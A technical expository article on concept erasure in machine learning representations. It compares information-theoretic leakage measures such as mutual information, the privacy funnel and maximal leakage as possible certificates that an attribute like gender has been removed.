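# Privacy measures from information theory as guarantees that a concept has been erased

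## What must a certificate of concept leakage show?

Concept erasure means removing one chosen attribute from the internal representations of a machine learning model. A language model, for example, turns each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which other programs then use in place of the text. These vectors often contain information that their users don't want. A vector computed from a résumé may encode the applicant's gender as well as their skills. An erasure method edits the vector so that nobody can recover the gender from it, while preserving as much of the other information as possible.

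*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) mentions two possible users of concept erasure: an employer who wants to be sure that gender plays no part in screening résumés, and a company that distributes representations and wants to hide the gender or race of the people behind the data. Interpretability researchers also use erasure. *LEACE* (2023) introduces an erasure method of the same name and uses it to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of a language model, to find out how much the model relies on it. In each case, someone needs grounds for saying that the concept is gone.

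Let S be the concept, a random variable with few values, X the original representation, and Z the released representation that an adversary sees. They form a chain, S → X → Z. The mechanism that turns X into Z, written P(Z|X), may be random, but it does not take S as an input, so Z can depend on S only through X. This restriction is practical because an eraser that needs no concept label also works on new, unlabelled inputs.

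Erasure is perfect when Z is statistically independent of S. Releasing pure noise achieves this but is useless. Real methods try to keep as much of X as they can and usually leave some trace of S in Z. A certificate is a proved upper bound on the size of that trace, valid against every adversary the proof covers.

### Mutual information and the best guess

The usual measure of the trace is mutual information. Uncertainty about S before anyone sees Z is the entropy H(S) = −Σ P(s) log P(s), and H(S|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

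I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z) = Σ P(s,z) log [P(s|z) / P(s)].

The ratio inside the logarithm is the lift, the factor by which an output z multiplies the probability of the value s. Mutual information is therefore the average log lift, and it is zero exactly when S and Z are independent. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.693 nats, so no representation can leak more than that about its outcome.

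Another measure of leakage is how often an adversary would guess S correctly. The best any classifier can do is to name the most likely value of S given z, which succeeds with probability Σ P(z) max P(s|z), where the sum runs over outputs and the maximum over values of S. Without Z, the adversary would name the most common value and succeed with probability max P(s).

The two measures can disagree even in tiny examples. Let S be a fair coin, with X ignored for now. Channel A reveals S with probability 0.01 and otherwise outputs a blank. Channel B always outputs a value, flipping S with probability 0.45.

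| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | S with probability 0.01, otherwise a blank | S, flipped with probability 0.45 |
| Mutual information | 0.0069 nats | 0.0050 nats |
| Best guessing accuracy | 50.5% | 55% |

Channel A reveals the whole 0.693 nats 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, so it leaks 0.0069 nats on average. The adversary is always right in that 1% of cases and right half the time otherwise, or 50.5% overall. For channel B, the remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 45% of the time, 0.6881 nats. Subtracting this from 0.6931 gives a leakage of 0.0050 nats. The adversary guesses the channel's output and is right 55% of the time.

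Channel A leaks nearly 40% more by mutual information, but channel B gives the adversary ten times the guessing advantage (5 percentage points over a coin toss, compared with half a point). This is because a small bias barely changes the entropy. If an output is right with probability ½ + δ, the guessing advantage is δ but the mutual information is only about 2δ². In channel A, both quantities grow in proportion to the probability of full disclosure.

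Mutual information can also rank two systems in the wrong order when the secret is more complex than a coin flip. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, retell an example of Smith's, applied here to a random 64-bit secret. One system publishes the entire secret whenever it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes the number 1. Another always publishes the first nine bits. The first leaks about 8.17 bits of mutual information and the second leaks 9, yet an adversary guesses the whole secret at least one time in eight from the first system and one time in 2⁵⁵ from the second. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) attributes the mismatch to Shannon having designed the measure for communication over many uses of a channel, where averages matter. An adversary often sees only one output or a few.

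### Why a failed probe certifies nothing

In practice, researchers test erasure with a probe, a classifier trained to predict S from Z. If the probe does well, the concept is still there, but the concept may also remain when the probe does no better than chance.

The data processing inequality shows what is wrong with that. Processing a variable further, without fresh access to S, cannot add information about S. A probe computes its prediction Ŝ from Z, so

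I(S;Ŝ) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X).

An upper bound on I(S;Z) thus carries over to every classifier anyone might later build on Z. A probe's result bounds the same quantity from below. (The inequality assumes that Z is all the adversary has. If Z is S scrambled with a secret key, Z alone may reveal nothing, and Z together with the key reveals everything.)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, work out the size of the gap. Suppose a probe assigns probability q(s|z) to each concept value, and let H_q(S|Z) be its cross-entropy, the average of −log q(s|z) over the data. Then

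I(S;Z) = [H(S) − H_q(S|Z)] + E[KL(P(·|z) ‖ q(·|z))].

The experimenter measures the bracket. The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, and its size is unknown because the true probabilities are. Channel B leaks 0.0050 nats, but a probe that always predicts 50:50 yields an estimate of zero. A probe that picks up the right pattern but is overconfident, assigning 60% where the truth is 55%, yields an estimate slightly below zero.

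Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary, trained alongside it, tried to recover the author's race, for which dialect served as a proxy. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0% on a balanced dataset, which is about chance, so by that test the erasure was complete. They then froze the network and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data. The new attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The original adversary had failed because the network was tuned against that particular adversary. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, state that one attacker's performance is not sufficient evidence that a representation is robust.

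Testing has since improved. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train several nonlinear probes and report the highest accuracy among them. On three standard datasets, after erasure with the best earlier method, these probes still scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on fine-tuned language models and 8 to 12 points above on models that had not been fine-tuned. Their method, Obliviator, reduces the probes' accuracy to about chance. It minimises a kernel statistic whose population value is zero only under independence, so there is good reason to expect it to work. But training uses only an estimate of that statistic from a finite sample, and the final check is still the highest accuracy among a handful of classifiers.

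More probes would not prove that the concept has been erased. Suppose a fixed, arbitrary list assigns 0 or 1 to every possible vector, and the concept S is always the entry for the representation Z. Then Z determines S completely, but a researcher with a million samples, all of them different vectors, would see labels that look like coin tosses, and every probe would score about 50% on new vectors. Samples alone cannot distinguish this case from perfect erasure. No one expects a real representation to work this way, but ruling it out requires either an assumption about the data or knowledge of the mechanism, such as the noise its designer added.

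Proofs of erasure exist for restricted families of classifiers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines guardedness as the inability of a specific family of classifiers to predict the concept. The central theorem of *LEACE* is that no linear predictor can beat a constant one, under any convex loss, if and only if every concept group has the same average vector. The LEACE method equalises those averages with the smallest possible edit. This is a real certificate, but its scope is narrow. Suppose Z is a single number, equal to 0 when S = 0 and to +1 or −1, at random, when S = 1. Both groups average zero, so the theorem applies and logistic regression learns nothing, yet the absolute value of Z is exactly S. Even a simple cutoff at 0.5 predicts S correctly 75% of the time, which the theorem doesn't rule out because accuracy is not a convex loss.

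Guarantees against nonlinear adversaries are weaker in 2026. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes existing nonlinear methods as offering only limited guarantees of complete removal. It proves a guarantee for its own method, but the theorem assumes that Z and S are independent in the population, and the paper acknowledges that training on finite data does not ensure this. The theorem shows that if Z also allows perfect reconstruction of X once S is supplied, then Z keeps everything else in X. It therefore assumes the independence that a certificate of leakage would have to establish.

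### Worst case over what?

Other ways to bound leakage from privacy research include the privacy funnel, maximal leakage, local information privacy and differential privacy. Such guarantees are often called "worst-case", which can mean the worst case over at least four things: the classifier, the output, the prior and the adversary's target.

A certificate must first cover the classifiers that probing leaves untested. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of information relative to a set of permitted predictors, and shows that it becomes ordinary mutual information when every predictor is permitted. A bound on mutual information therefore covers every classifier, including those that nobody has the computing power to run, which can make it too strict. For example, an encrypted message has high mutual information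 with its contents, though a reader without the key learns almost nothing from it. The restricted version matches everyday intuition better and can be estimated from samples with statistical guarantees. But it violates the data processing inequality, because processing such as decryption can make more information usable, so a bound for one set of predictors fails against an adversary who transforms Z first.

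Mutual information is a weak guarantee about any single output because it averages over all of them. On channel A, the log lift is 0 for 99 outputs in a hundred and ln 2, the maximum for a fair coin, for the remaining one. If the channel processed a million people, it would completely expose about ten thousand of them, and the mutual information would still be 0.0069 nats. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) makes the general point that a bound on mutual information is compatible with rare but arbitrarily large disclosures. A disclosure can be arbitrarily large only if the concept value is rare, because the lift of a value s cannot exceed 1/P(s). If one person in a thousand has a particular religion, an output that reveals it multiplies its probability by a thousand. The bound does limit how often full disclosure can happen. A channel that reveals S with probability p and is otherwise blank leaks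 p·H(S), so under a bound of β, p can be at most β/H(S).

Mutual information depends on the prior, which is the distribution of S before anyone sees Z. Its maximum over all priors is the capacity of the channel, which *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) identifies with worst-case leakage. For channels A and B the fair coin is the worst prior, so the figures in the table are also the capacities. A skewed prior changes the mutual information, and guessing accuracy can then fail to detect leakage. Suppose 90% of people have S = 0 and S passes through channel B. Mutual information falls to about 0.0018 nats. The best guess is "0" whatever the output, because an output of 1 raises the probability of S = 1 only from 10% to about 12%. Even the best possible classifier therefore scores exactly 90%, the same as always guessing the majority. That score is the usual benchmark for full erasure,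 but here it does not prove independence, because S and Z are still dependent.

Concept erasure normally assumes that the adversary wants to learn a specified concept S, such as gender. Issa and colleagues instead consider an adversary who wants some function of X, possibly a randomised one, that the system's designer does not know. Their example is a password inferred from the timing of keystrokes. A bound that holds for every such target covers gender, age and anything else X contains. This is far more than erasing one concept requires, and it restricts how much of X can survive in Z. The bound is also not "worst-case" in every sense. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* that maximal leakage takes the worst case over targets but averages over outputs, so it can stay small even when a rare output reveals the secret completely.

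## What does the privacy funnel tell us about erasing a concept?

Erasing a concept usually has a cost, because the numbers that give away S also carry information worth keeping. The privacy funnel measures this cost. For each amount of information u that Z must keep about X, it gives the smallest leakage any mechanism can achieve:

G(u) = min I(S;Z), over all mechanisms P(Z|X) with I(X;Z) ≥ u.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues introduced the privacy funnel in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) for people who send data to an analyst in return for a service. The analyst needs the data to provide the service, but can also use it to infer something private. A company that distributes representations has the same problem, since its customers might also look for gender in the vectors. The name refers to the information bottleneck, an older method with the opposite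 aim, which compresses X while keeping as much information about S as possible.

### Why mutual information appears twice

Makhdoumi and colleagues model an adversary who states a belief q, a probability for each value of S, and incurs a loss C(s,q) when the true value is s. The adversary picks the belief with the lowest expected loss before seeing Z, and picks again after seeing Z = z. The average drop in loss, ΔC, measures how much Z reveals about S.

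Under log-loss, the loss is −log q(s), so a confident wrong belief is penalized heavily. The true distribution minimizes the average loss, which is H(S) before Z is observed and H(S|Z) afterwards. Observing Z therefore reduces the average loss by I(S;Z). Utility is measured the same way. If the loss for reconstructing x from z is −log P(x|z), the average loss is H(X|Z), and keeping that at most D is the same as requiring I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) − D.

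An adversary may care about some other cost, such as the number of wrong guesses. Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that if no cost exceeds L in size, then

ΔC ≤ 2√2 · L · √I(S;Z).

The proof first bounds the gain at a single output z by 4L times the total variation between P(S|z) and P(S), which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds this total variation by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the same distributions. The average of this divergence over outputs is I(S;Z), so the average total variation is at most √(I(S;Z)/2), because the square root is concave.

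The theorem's constant makes its bound loose. Channel B, the coin flipped with probability 0.45, leaks 0.0050 nats. With a loss of 1 per wrong guess, the theorem bounds an adversary's gain at 20 percentage points, while the true gain is 5. A tighter bound holds for guessing alone. Seeing z cannot raise the chance of a correct guess by more than the total variation, so the average gain is at most √(I(S;Z)/2). For channel B this is 5 points, almost exactly the true gain. This bound guarantees that no classifier beats blind guessing by more than one point only if I(S;Z) is below 0.0002 nats.

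### How much has to leak

The exact funnel is known for only a few distributions, but Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, prove that it always lies between two simple bounds:

max{0, u − H(X|S)} ≤ G(u) ≤ u · I(S;X)/H(X).

The lower bound follows from splitting the information Z carries about X into two parts. Since Z depends on S only through X, I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S). The last term is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows the concept S, and it cannot exceed H(X|S), the uncertainty left in X once S is known. So if Z keeps u nats of information about X, at least u − H(X|S) of them must be about S. A mechanism meets this bound exactly when Z and S together determine X.

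The upper bound comes from a mechanism that releases X unchanged with probability p and a blank otherwise. This keeps p·H(X) nats about X and leaks p·I(S;X) nats about S. Setting p = u/H(X) gives the right-hand side. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) describes the same mechanism for the reverse problem, which maximises the information kept under a cap on leakage.

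Suppose that X consists of two independent fair bits, S and W. Then H(X) is 1.386 nats, and both I(S;X) and H(X|S) are 0.693. Releasing W alone keeps 0.693 nats, half the information in X, and leaks nothing about S. Each nat kept beyond that adds at least one nat of leakage, so a mechanism that keeps 1.04 nats, three quarters of the information in X, must leak at least 0.347. Releasing both bits three quarters of the time would keep the same amount but leak 0.52.

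Two different mechanisms achieve the minimum of 0.347. Both always release W. One also releases the true value of S half the time, and the other always releases a copy of S that is wrong 11% of the time.

| | W, plus S half the time | W, plus a noisy S every time |
|---|---|---|
| Information kept about X | 1.04 nats | 1.04 nats |
| Leakage about S | 0.347 nats | 0.347 nats |
| Best guessing accuracy | 75% | 89% |
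| Outputs that reveal S with certainty | half | none |

The two columns are equally good by the funnel's standard, but someone worried about an adversary's average accuracy would prefer the left one, while someone who must never be identified with certainty would prefer the right.

In the next example, the concept and the rest of the data cannot be pulled apart. Let S be a fair coin and X a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Perfect erasure requires each output z to be equally likely under both values of S. But

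P(z|S=0) − P(z|S=1) = 0.8 · [P(z|X=0) − P(z|X=1)],

so if the left side is zero, the right side is too, and Z is independent of X as well. Erasing the concept perfectly therefore destroys everything. The lower bound gives no warning of this. H(X|S) is 0.325 nats, so the bound leaves open the possibility of keeping 0.325 nats at no leakage, whereas the true figure is zero.

Asoodeh and colleagues show that in symmetric binary cases like this one the funnel coincides with the upper bound, a straight line on which each nat kept about X leaks 0.53 nats about S. The mechanism that leaks least releases X in full for some people and nothing for the rest. To keep a quarter of the information in X (0.173 nats), it releases X for one person in four and leaks 0.092 nats. Adding noise to everyone's X until the same amount of information remains leaks 0.108 nats. Yet the noisy version never lets an adversary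 be more than 73% sure of anyone's S, while the first mechanism lets the adversary be 90% sure for a quarter of the people.

### When perfect erasure leaves something behind

Calmon and colleagues show that when S and X take finitely many values, an eraser can reveal nothing about S and still keep some information about X if and only if some function f(X), not identically zero, averages to zero within every concept group. Given such an f, the eraser outputs 1 with probability ½ − c·f(x) and 2 otherwise, where c > 0 is small enough to keep both probabilities between 0 and 1. Within each group, the output is 1 with probability ½, so it carries no information about S, but it still depends on x.

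Finding f means solving one linear equation for each value of S, with one unknown for each value of X. If X has more values than S, there are more unknowns than equations, so a solution always exists. Otherwise, whether one exists depends on the principal inertia components of S and X. The first component is the largest squared correlation that any function of S can have with any function of X. Each later component is the largest squared correlation among functions uncorrelated with those already used. In this case, useful perfect erasure is possible only if the smallest component is zero. The noisy copy has a single component, 0.8² = 0.64, so perfect erasure could not keep any information about X.

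(A footnote in the paper says that for a binary S, perfect erasure with some utility requires S and X to be independent. By the paper's own definitions this holds only if X is binary too. The two-bit example has a binary S and keeps half of X.)

Concept erasure passes this test easily, since gender has a handful of values and a representation has astronomically many. But the theorem guarantees only some utility. The construction in its proof releases at most one bit, and the amount it guarantees can shrink towards zero as the rarest value of X becomes rarer. Erasing data in batches can help, because when an eraser jointly processes the data of n independent people, the smallest component is the original one raised to the power n. The lowest achievable ratio of leakage to retained information is at most this component, so for ten noisy copies it is at most 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.012.

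Perfect erasure is also attractive because it means independence under every measure of leakage, so average-case and worst-case leakage are both zero.

### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* renames the privacy funnel the erasure funnel and looks for mechanisms on its flat part, where leakage is zero. There, Z can keep at most H(X|S) of information about X. The paper assumes that X takes finitely many values and that no representation occurs in more than one concept group, so X determines S.

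Under these assumptions, an eraser can reach the ceiling if the groups have the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order. Suppose men have representations x₁ and x₂, women have x₃ and x₄, and both members of each pair are equally likely. The eraser sends x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another. The output is then independent of gender, and anyone who knows both the output and the gender can recover X exactly. The paper calls such erasers perfect erasure functions. They do not take S as an input, so they must infer it from X to apply the right group's mapping.

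When the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser cannot reach the ceiling. It fixes a common output distribution Q and maps each group's representations onto it at random, using the joint distribution of input and output with the lowest entropy, known as a minimum entropy coupling. Suppose that men's two representations have probabilities ½ and ½, women's have ¾ and ¼, and the groups are equally large. With Q = (½, ½), men's representations map one to one. Women's common representation is too probable for one output, so the eraser sends it to the other output a third of the time, where it mixes with the rare one. This keeps 0.454 nats, compared with a ceiling of 0.628. Choosing Q = (¾, ¼) keeps only 0.389.

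Finding a minimum entropy coupling is NP-hard, but a greedy method gets within 0.53 bits of the optimum. Finding the best Q is an open problem. The paper tries each group's own distribution and a candidate found by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. It leaves mechanisms that allow some leakage to future work. When it discusses them, it treats the upper bound on the funnel as the minimum leakage, but in the two-bit example the true minimum is lower.

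The synthetic experiments use three-dimensional vectors from a finite set, with two concept groups and 10,000 samples from each. When the groups had equal distributions, the perfect erasure function reduced estimated leakage to zero and kept as much information about the original vectors as is theoretically possible. When the distributions were unequal, estimated leakage was still zero, but the function kept less information than the theoretical maximum. The linear methods LEACE and INLP kept much of the information in the vectors but leaked a lot about the concept. FaRM and KRaM, two nonlinear methods that train a neural network, erased the concept well but lost much of the other information.

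The real-data experiments erased gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from 3,072-dimensional GPT-4 embeddings of online comments, which had six religious labels. In both, the method leaked less about the erased concept than every competitor and kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones. Classifiers trained on the erased comments to predict toxicity also treated the religious groups more equally, with little loss of accuracy. All the leakage figures come from probes, so they are only lower bounds. The independence proof doesn't rule out further leakage, because it requires the true distribution of X in each group. For real embeddings, the method has only a kernel density estimate, which spreads a little probability around each sample.

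The assumption of finitely many values is harmless for a fixed vocabulary of word vectors, but it matters more for text. In a collection of comments, nearly every embedding occurs once, so each group's observed distribution is uniform over its own samples. If the groups are equally large, *any* one-to-one pairing of their vectors then counts as perfect erasure with maximum utility. Such a pairing doesn't specify how to map the embedding of a new comment. An arbitrary pairing would also scramble the geometry that makes embeddings useful, yet its mutual information is the same as that of a meaningful one.

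The utility term is a worse measure when X is continuous. A single coordinate of a continuous vector has infinite mutual information with the whole vector, so an eraser that keeps only that coordinate still achieves the maximum u. Asoodeh and colleagues add Gaussian noise and round the result to keep the mutual information finite, and find that some properties of the discrete funnel no longer hold. Experiments on real embeddings mostly avoid the problem by measuring how well a neural network can reconstruct X from Z.

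The assumption that the groups are disjoint is harder to defend, because it requires that some classifier could identify the concept from X without error. Many biographies reveal the writer's gender in every sentence, but a tweet may contain no trace of the author's race. If the same vector can come from either group, the vector does not determine which map the eraser should apply.

### The same criterion for continuous vectors

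*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) keeps the goal of perfect erasure at maximum utility, but replaces the reordering of finite lists with a separate smooth, invertible map from each concept group to the same distribution. Because the paper considers overlap between groups inevitable in real representations, its theory assumes an oracle that always identifies the concept from X. It justifies this assumption on the grounds that probes often come close to doing so.

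In practice, a trained classifier replaces the oracle. The method rotates the vectors, then stretches each coordinate separately within each group until its distribution is standard normal, and repeats this 70 to 150 times. With a perfect oracle, every group would converge to the same Gaussian distribution. Each misclassified vector goes through the wrong group's map, which adds an error that further rounds may not remove. Saillenfest derives an upper bound on this error but gives no guarantee that the groups end up aligned.

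The first round mostly shifts the groups so that their centres coincide, which preserves much of the geometry. In the GloVe vectors, the similarity between words correlated with human ratings about as well after erasure (0.71) as before (0.70), while FaRM reduced the correlation to 0.53 and KRaM to 0.33. However, only 19% of each word's nearest neighbours stayed the same.

After erasure with MUtE, probes scored 53.2% for gender on Bias in Bios, a set of online biographies, and 50.2% for race on a set of tweets. Saillenfest describes this as the level reached by always naming the larger group. But another result in the paper shows that the erased biography vectors still contain information about gender. If they were independent of gender, a classifier trained on them to predict occupations would predict each occupation equally often for men and for women, apart from sampling error, which is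 small with about 98,000 test biographies. The measured gap was 0.391, down from 0.572 before erasure. FaRM and KRaM didn't achieve independence either, with gaps of 0.314 and 0.285, and they reduced occupation accuracy more, from 80.0% to 55.4% and 51.2%, compared with 70.2% for MUtE.

### How hard is the funnel to compute?

Leakage is a convex function of the mechanism, but the requirement I(X;Z) ≥ u can make it hard to minimise. The requirement excludes a convex set of mechanisms, those that keep too little information about X, and this leaves a set that is not convex. A search can therefore get stuck at a local minimum.

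*The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, October 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the funnel for every finite distribution, or even approximate it to within 1/(4|X|²) bits, where |X| is the number of values X can take.

The proof turns the clique problem, which is known to be hard, into a funnel problem. The clique problem asks whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to one another. X is a random directed edge from an enlarged version of the graph. S is either that edge or a pair made up of that edge and another that cannot share a clique with it. If Z narrows X down to the edges of a single clique, then S and Z together determine X, and the mechanism meets the lower bound u − H(X|S). For a suitable u, some mechanism meets the bound if the graph has a clique of size k, and otherwise every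 mechanism misses it by a small, known amount. Computing the funnel accurately enough would therefore solve the clique problem.

The theorem rules out a fast general method that always finds the exact optimum. With a thousand possible representations, it also rules out fast approximation to within a quarter of a millionth of a bit, but no one needs that accuracy in practice. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open whether coarser approximation is hard too. Their proof lets the secret have up to |X|² values, so it doesn't cover a binary concept, such as gender in most datasets.

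Existing solvers don't guarantee an optimal solution. The greedy algorithm of Makhdoumi and colleagues starts by releasing X unchanged, then repeatedly merges the two outputs whose merger reduces leakage most, as long as Z keeps at least u nats of information about X. They tested it on US census records from 1994, hiding age and income while releasing age, gender and education. They also ran it in reverse to see how much a mechanism with the same utility might leak if it were chosen without regard for privacy. In the two-bit example, the greedy algorithm finds the best solution and releases W. On the noisy copy it fails badly, because merging the only two outputs would remove all information about X. When required to keep a quarter of the information in X, it has to release all of X and leaks 0.368 nats, four times the minimum.

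Other solvers search over random mechanisms. Difference-of-convex methods write the usual objective, I(S;Z) − β·I(X;Z), as one convex function minus another and solve a series of easier convex problems. Neural solvers train a network on approximations of the two terms. Bruno and Vaccaro's proof also covers this objective for every fixed rational β between 0 and 1. For β of 1 or more, the solution is to release X. In the synthetic tests of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, a difference-of-convex solver did about as well as linear erasure, keeping much of X but leaking a good deal of the concept.

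We can certify a given eraser even though the privacy funnel problem is NP-hard. If the joint distribution of S and X is known and finite, we can calculate I(S;Z) by summing over a table, however the eraser was found. It is much harder to prove that no other eraser would leak less. For real activations, we don't know the joint distribution, and a better solver would not help us find it.

Knowing the funnel exactly does not certify an eraser either. The funnel is a minimum over all mechanisms, so it gives only a lower bound on the leakage of any particular one, and a certificate needs an upper bound. In the two-bit example, G(0.693) is zero, but an eraser that releases S and withholds W also keeps 0.693 nats and leaks the entire concept.

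## What does maximal leakage guarantee?

Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Z can increase an adversary's chance of guessing correctly. Mutual information, which the privacy funnel minimises, limits that chance only indirectly, through inequalities such as Pinsker's. Maximal leakage is defined in terms of that chance, so bounding it also limits how accurate any classifier can be.

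The idea comes from research on computer programs that handle secrets. In 2009 Smith proposed measuring a secret's vulnerability, the probability that an adversary guesses it correctly in one try. Smith's measure, min-entropy leakage, is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing Z raises the vulnerability. In the pages reproduced in Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), Smith justifies allowing only one try by pointing out that m tries succeed with probability at most m times the vulnerability. A secret that is likely to be guessed in a few tries therefore already has a substantial chance of being guessed in one.

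Smith's measure depends on the prior, which is usually unknown. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, therefore take the largest ratio over all priors. Issa and colleagues keep the prior fixed and vary what the adversary is after:

L(X→Z) = sup log [Pr(Û = U) / max P(u)].

The supremum is over every finite-valued target U and every way of computing a guess Û from Z. U can be anything statistically related to X, such as the writer's gender, employer or password, provided that Z depends on U only through X. If L(X→Z) is at most ℓ, an adversary whose best guess without seeing Z is correct with probability p will be correct with probability at most e^ℓ·p after seeing Z.

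A leakage of 0.0953 nats, for instance, corresponds to a factor of 1.1. A guess that was right 50% of the time can become right at most 55% of the time, and a one-in-a-million chance can rise only to 1.1 in a million. The factor is less informative for easy targets, since it would allow 90% to rise to 99%. Issa and colleagues also show that the probability of guessing any target correctly can't rise by more than 1 − e^(−ℓ), which is about 9 percentage points here.

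The definition includes targets that depend randomly on X, because considering only deterministic targets can miss a leak. In the earlier example where 90% of people have S = 0 and S passes through channel B, seeing Z doesn't help anyone guess S. But suppose these people work in ten equally large teams, nine with only S = 0 and one with only S = 1, and the adversary wants to guess someone's team. A blind guess is right 10% of the time. An adversary who guesses the S = 1 team when Z = 1 and any other team when Z = 0 is right 11% of the time.

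### A formula for the leakage

The definition covers infinitely many targets, and Issa and colleagues note that even a binary X may need a target with arbitrarily many values to come close to the supremum. For finite X and Z they nevertheless prove a simple formula:

L(X→Z) = log Σ_z max_x P(z|x).

The maximum is over inputs that occur with positive probability. If we write the mechanism as a table with a row for each input and a column for each output, the formula adds up the largest entry in each column and takes the logarithm of the sum.

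The proof has two halves. The first shows that no target can do better than the formula. An adversary who names the most likely u for each output is right with probability

Σ_z max_u Σ_x P(x) P(u|x) P(z|x).

Replacing P(z|x) with its largest value over all inputs gives an upper bound on the chance of success. That largest value doesn't depend on u or x, so it comes out of the inner sum, leaving P(u). The chance of success is therefore at most max P(u) · Σ_z max_x P(z|x). Dividing by max P(u), the chance of a correct blind guess, leaves the sum in the formula.

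The second half constructs a target that reaches this limit. Let p* be the probability of the rarest input. The construction, which Issa and colleagues call "shattering", divides every input into pieces of probability p*, with a smaller piece left over where p* doesn't divide P(x) evenly. When X = x, the target U is one of the pieces of x, drawn at random in proportion to their size. The largest pieces have probability p*, so the best blind guess succeeds with probability p*. After seeing z, the adversary guesses a full-sized piece of the input with the largest P(z|x). The probability that z occurs and this guess is right is p* · max_x P(z|x). Summing over outputs and dividing by p* gives the formula.

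The ten teams are an example of shattering, with p* = 0.1. The pieces depend only on the prior, so the same target is worst for every mechanism.

For channel A, which reveals a fair coin S with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank, the column maxima are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99. They add up to 1.01, so L(S→Z) is log 1.01, or 0.00995 nats. For channel B, both column maxima are 0.55, so the leakage is log 1.1, or 0.0953 nats. Channel B's maximal leakage is more than nine times channel A's, even though channel A has the higher mutual information. The adversary's accuracy is also higher on B, at 55% compared with 50.5% on A.

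Channel A still exposes one person in a hundred completely. The threat model of Issa and colleagues allows this, since outputs may reveal the target as long as they are rare.

### How mutual information misranks leaks

When Z is a deterministic function of X, every entry in the table is 0 or 1. Each output that occurs then adds 1 to the sum, so the maximal leakage is the log of the number of possible outputs. This makes it easy to work out the leakage of the two programs in Smith's example, which handle a random 64-bit secret. Smith also considers a program that publishes all but the last three bits.

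| What the program publishes | Mutual information | Maximal leakage | Chance of guessing the whole secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything if divisible by 8, otherwise 1 | 8.17 bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 |
| The first nine bits | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Everything except the last three bits | 61 bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 |

The divisibility program leaks slightly less than the one that publishes nine bits when measured by mutual information, but far more when measured by maximal leakage, which puts it level with the program that withholds only three bits. Maximal leakage therefore does not distinguish between two programs that, as Smith notes, pose different threats. The divisibility program reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise, while the other always narrows the secret down to eight candidates.

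Taking mutual information at its worst prior, which gives the channel's capacity, doesn't solve the problem. Braun and colleagues compare two channels for a secret with three values. Both output the true value two thirds of the time. When they err, one picks either wrong value with equal probability, while the other always picks the same wrong value for a given secret. Their capacities are ⅓ and ⅔ of a bit. If the three values are equally likely, an adversary guesses correctly two times in three from either channel, and both have a maximal leakage of one bit. (The higher capacity does reflect a real difference, since every output of that channel rules out one value with certainty.)

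Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, mention a family of measures between the two, called maximal α-leakage, which equals mutual information at α = 1 and maximal leakage at α = ∞.

### Other priors and other adversaries

The prior enters the formula only through its support, the set of inputs that can occur. This is because shattering cuts an uneven prior into pieces of nearly equal size, so common inputs lose their advantage. Braun and colleagues derive the same sum of column maxima differently. They assume the adversary is guessing the secret itself and show that the ratio of guessing chances is largest when the prior is uniform. A bound on maximal leakage therefore stays valid if common inputs become rare, or if the adversary's initial beliefs differ from those the designer assumed.

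Issa and colleagues vary the adversary in several ways and get the same quantity each time:

- The adversary has k guesses, and we compare the result with the best k blind guesses.
- A guess counts if it is close enough, as with a home address. Here the leakage can be lower if the space of possible answers is small.
- The adversary chooses the target after seeing Z, going for gender when the output gives that away and for religion when it doesn't.
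- Correct guesses differ in value, and the adversary maximises the average gain.

The first half of the proof covers all of these with small changes, because the factor max_x P(z|x) always comes out of the inner sum. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves a general version. If each output z is assigned a set of inputs that count as a success, and none of these sets has a prior probability above p, then X falls in the set for the observed output with probability at most e^L·p. The paper also proves that no smaller factor calculated from the mechanism alone works for every prior and every choice of sets.

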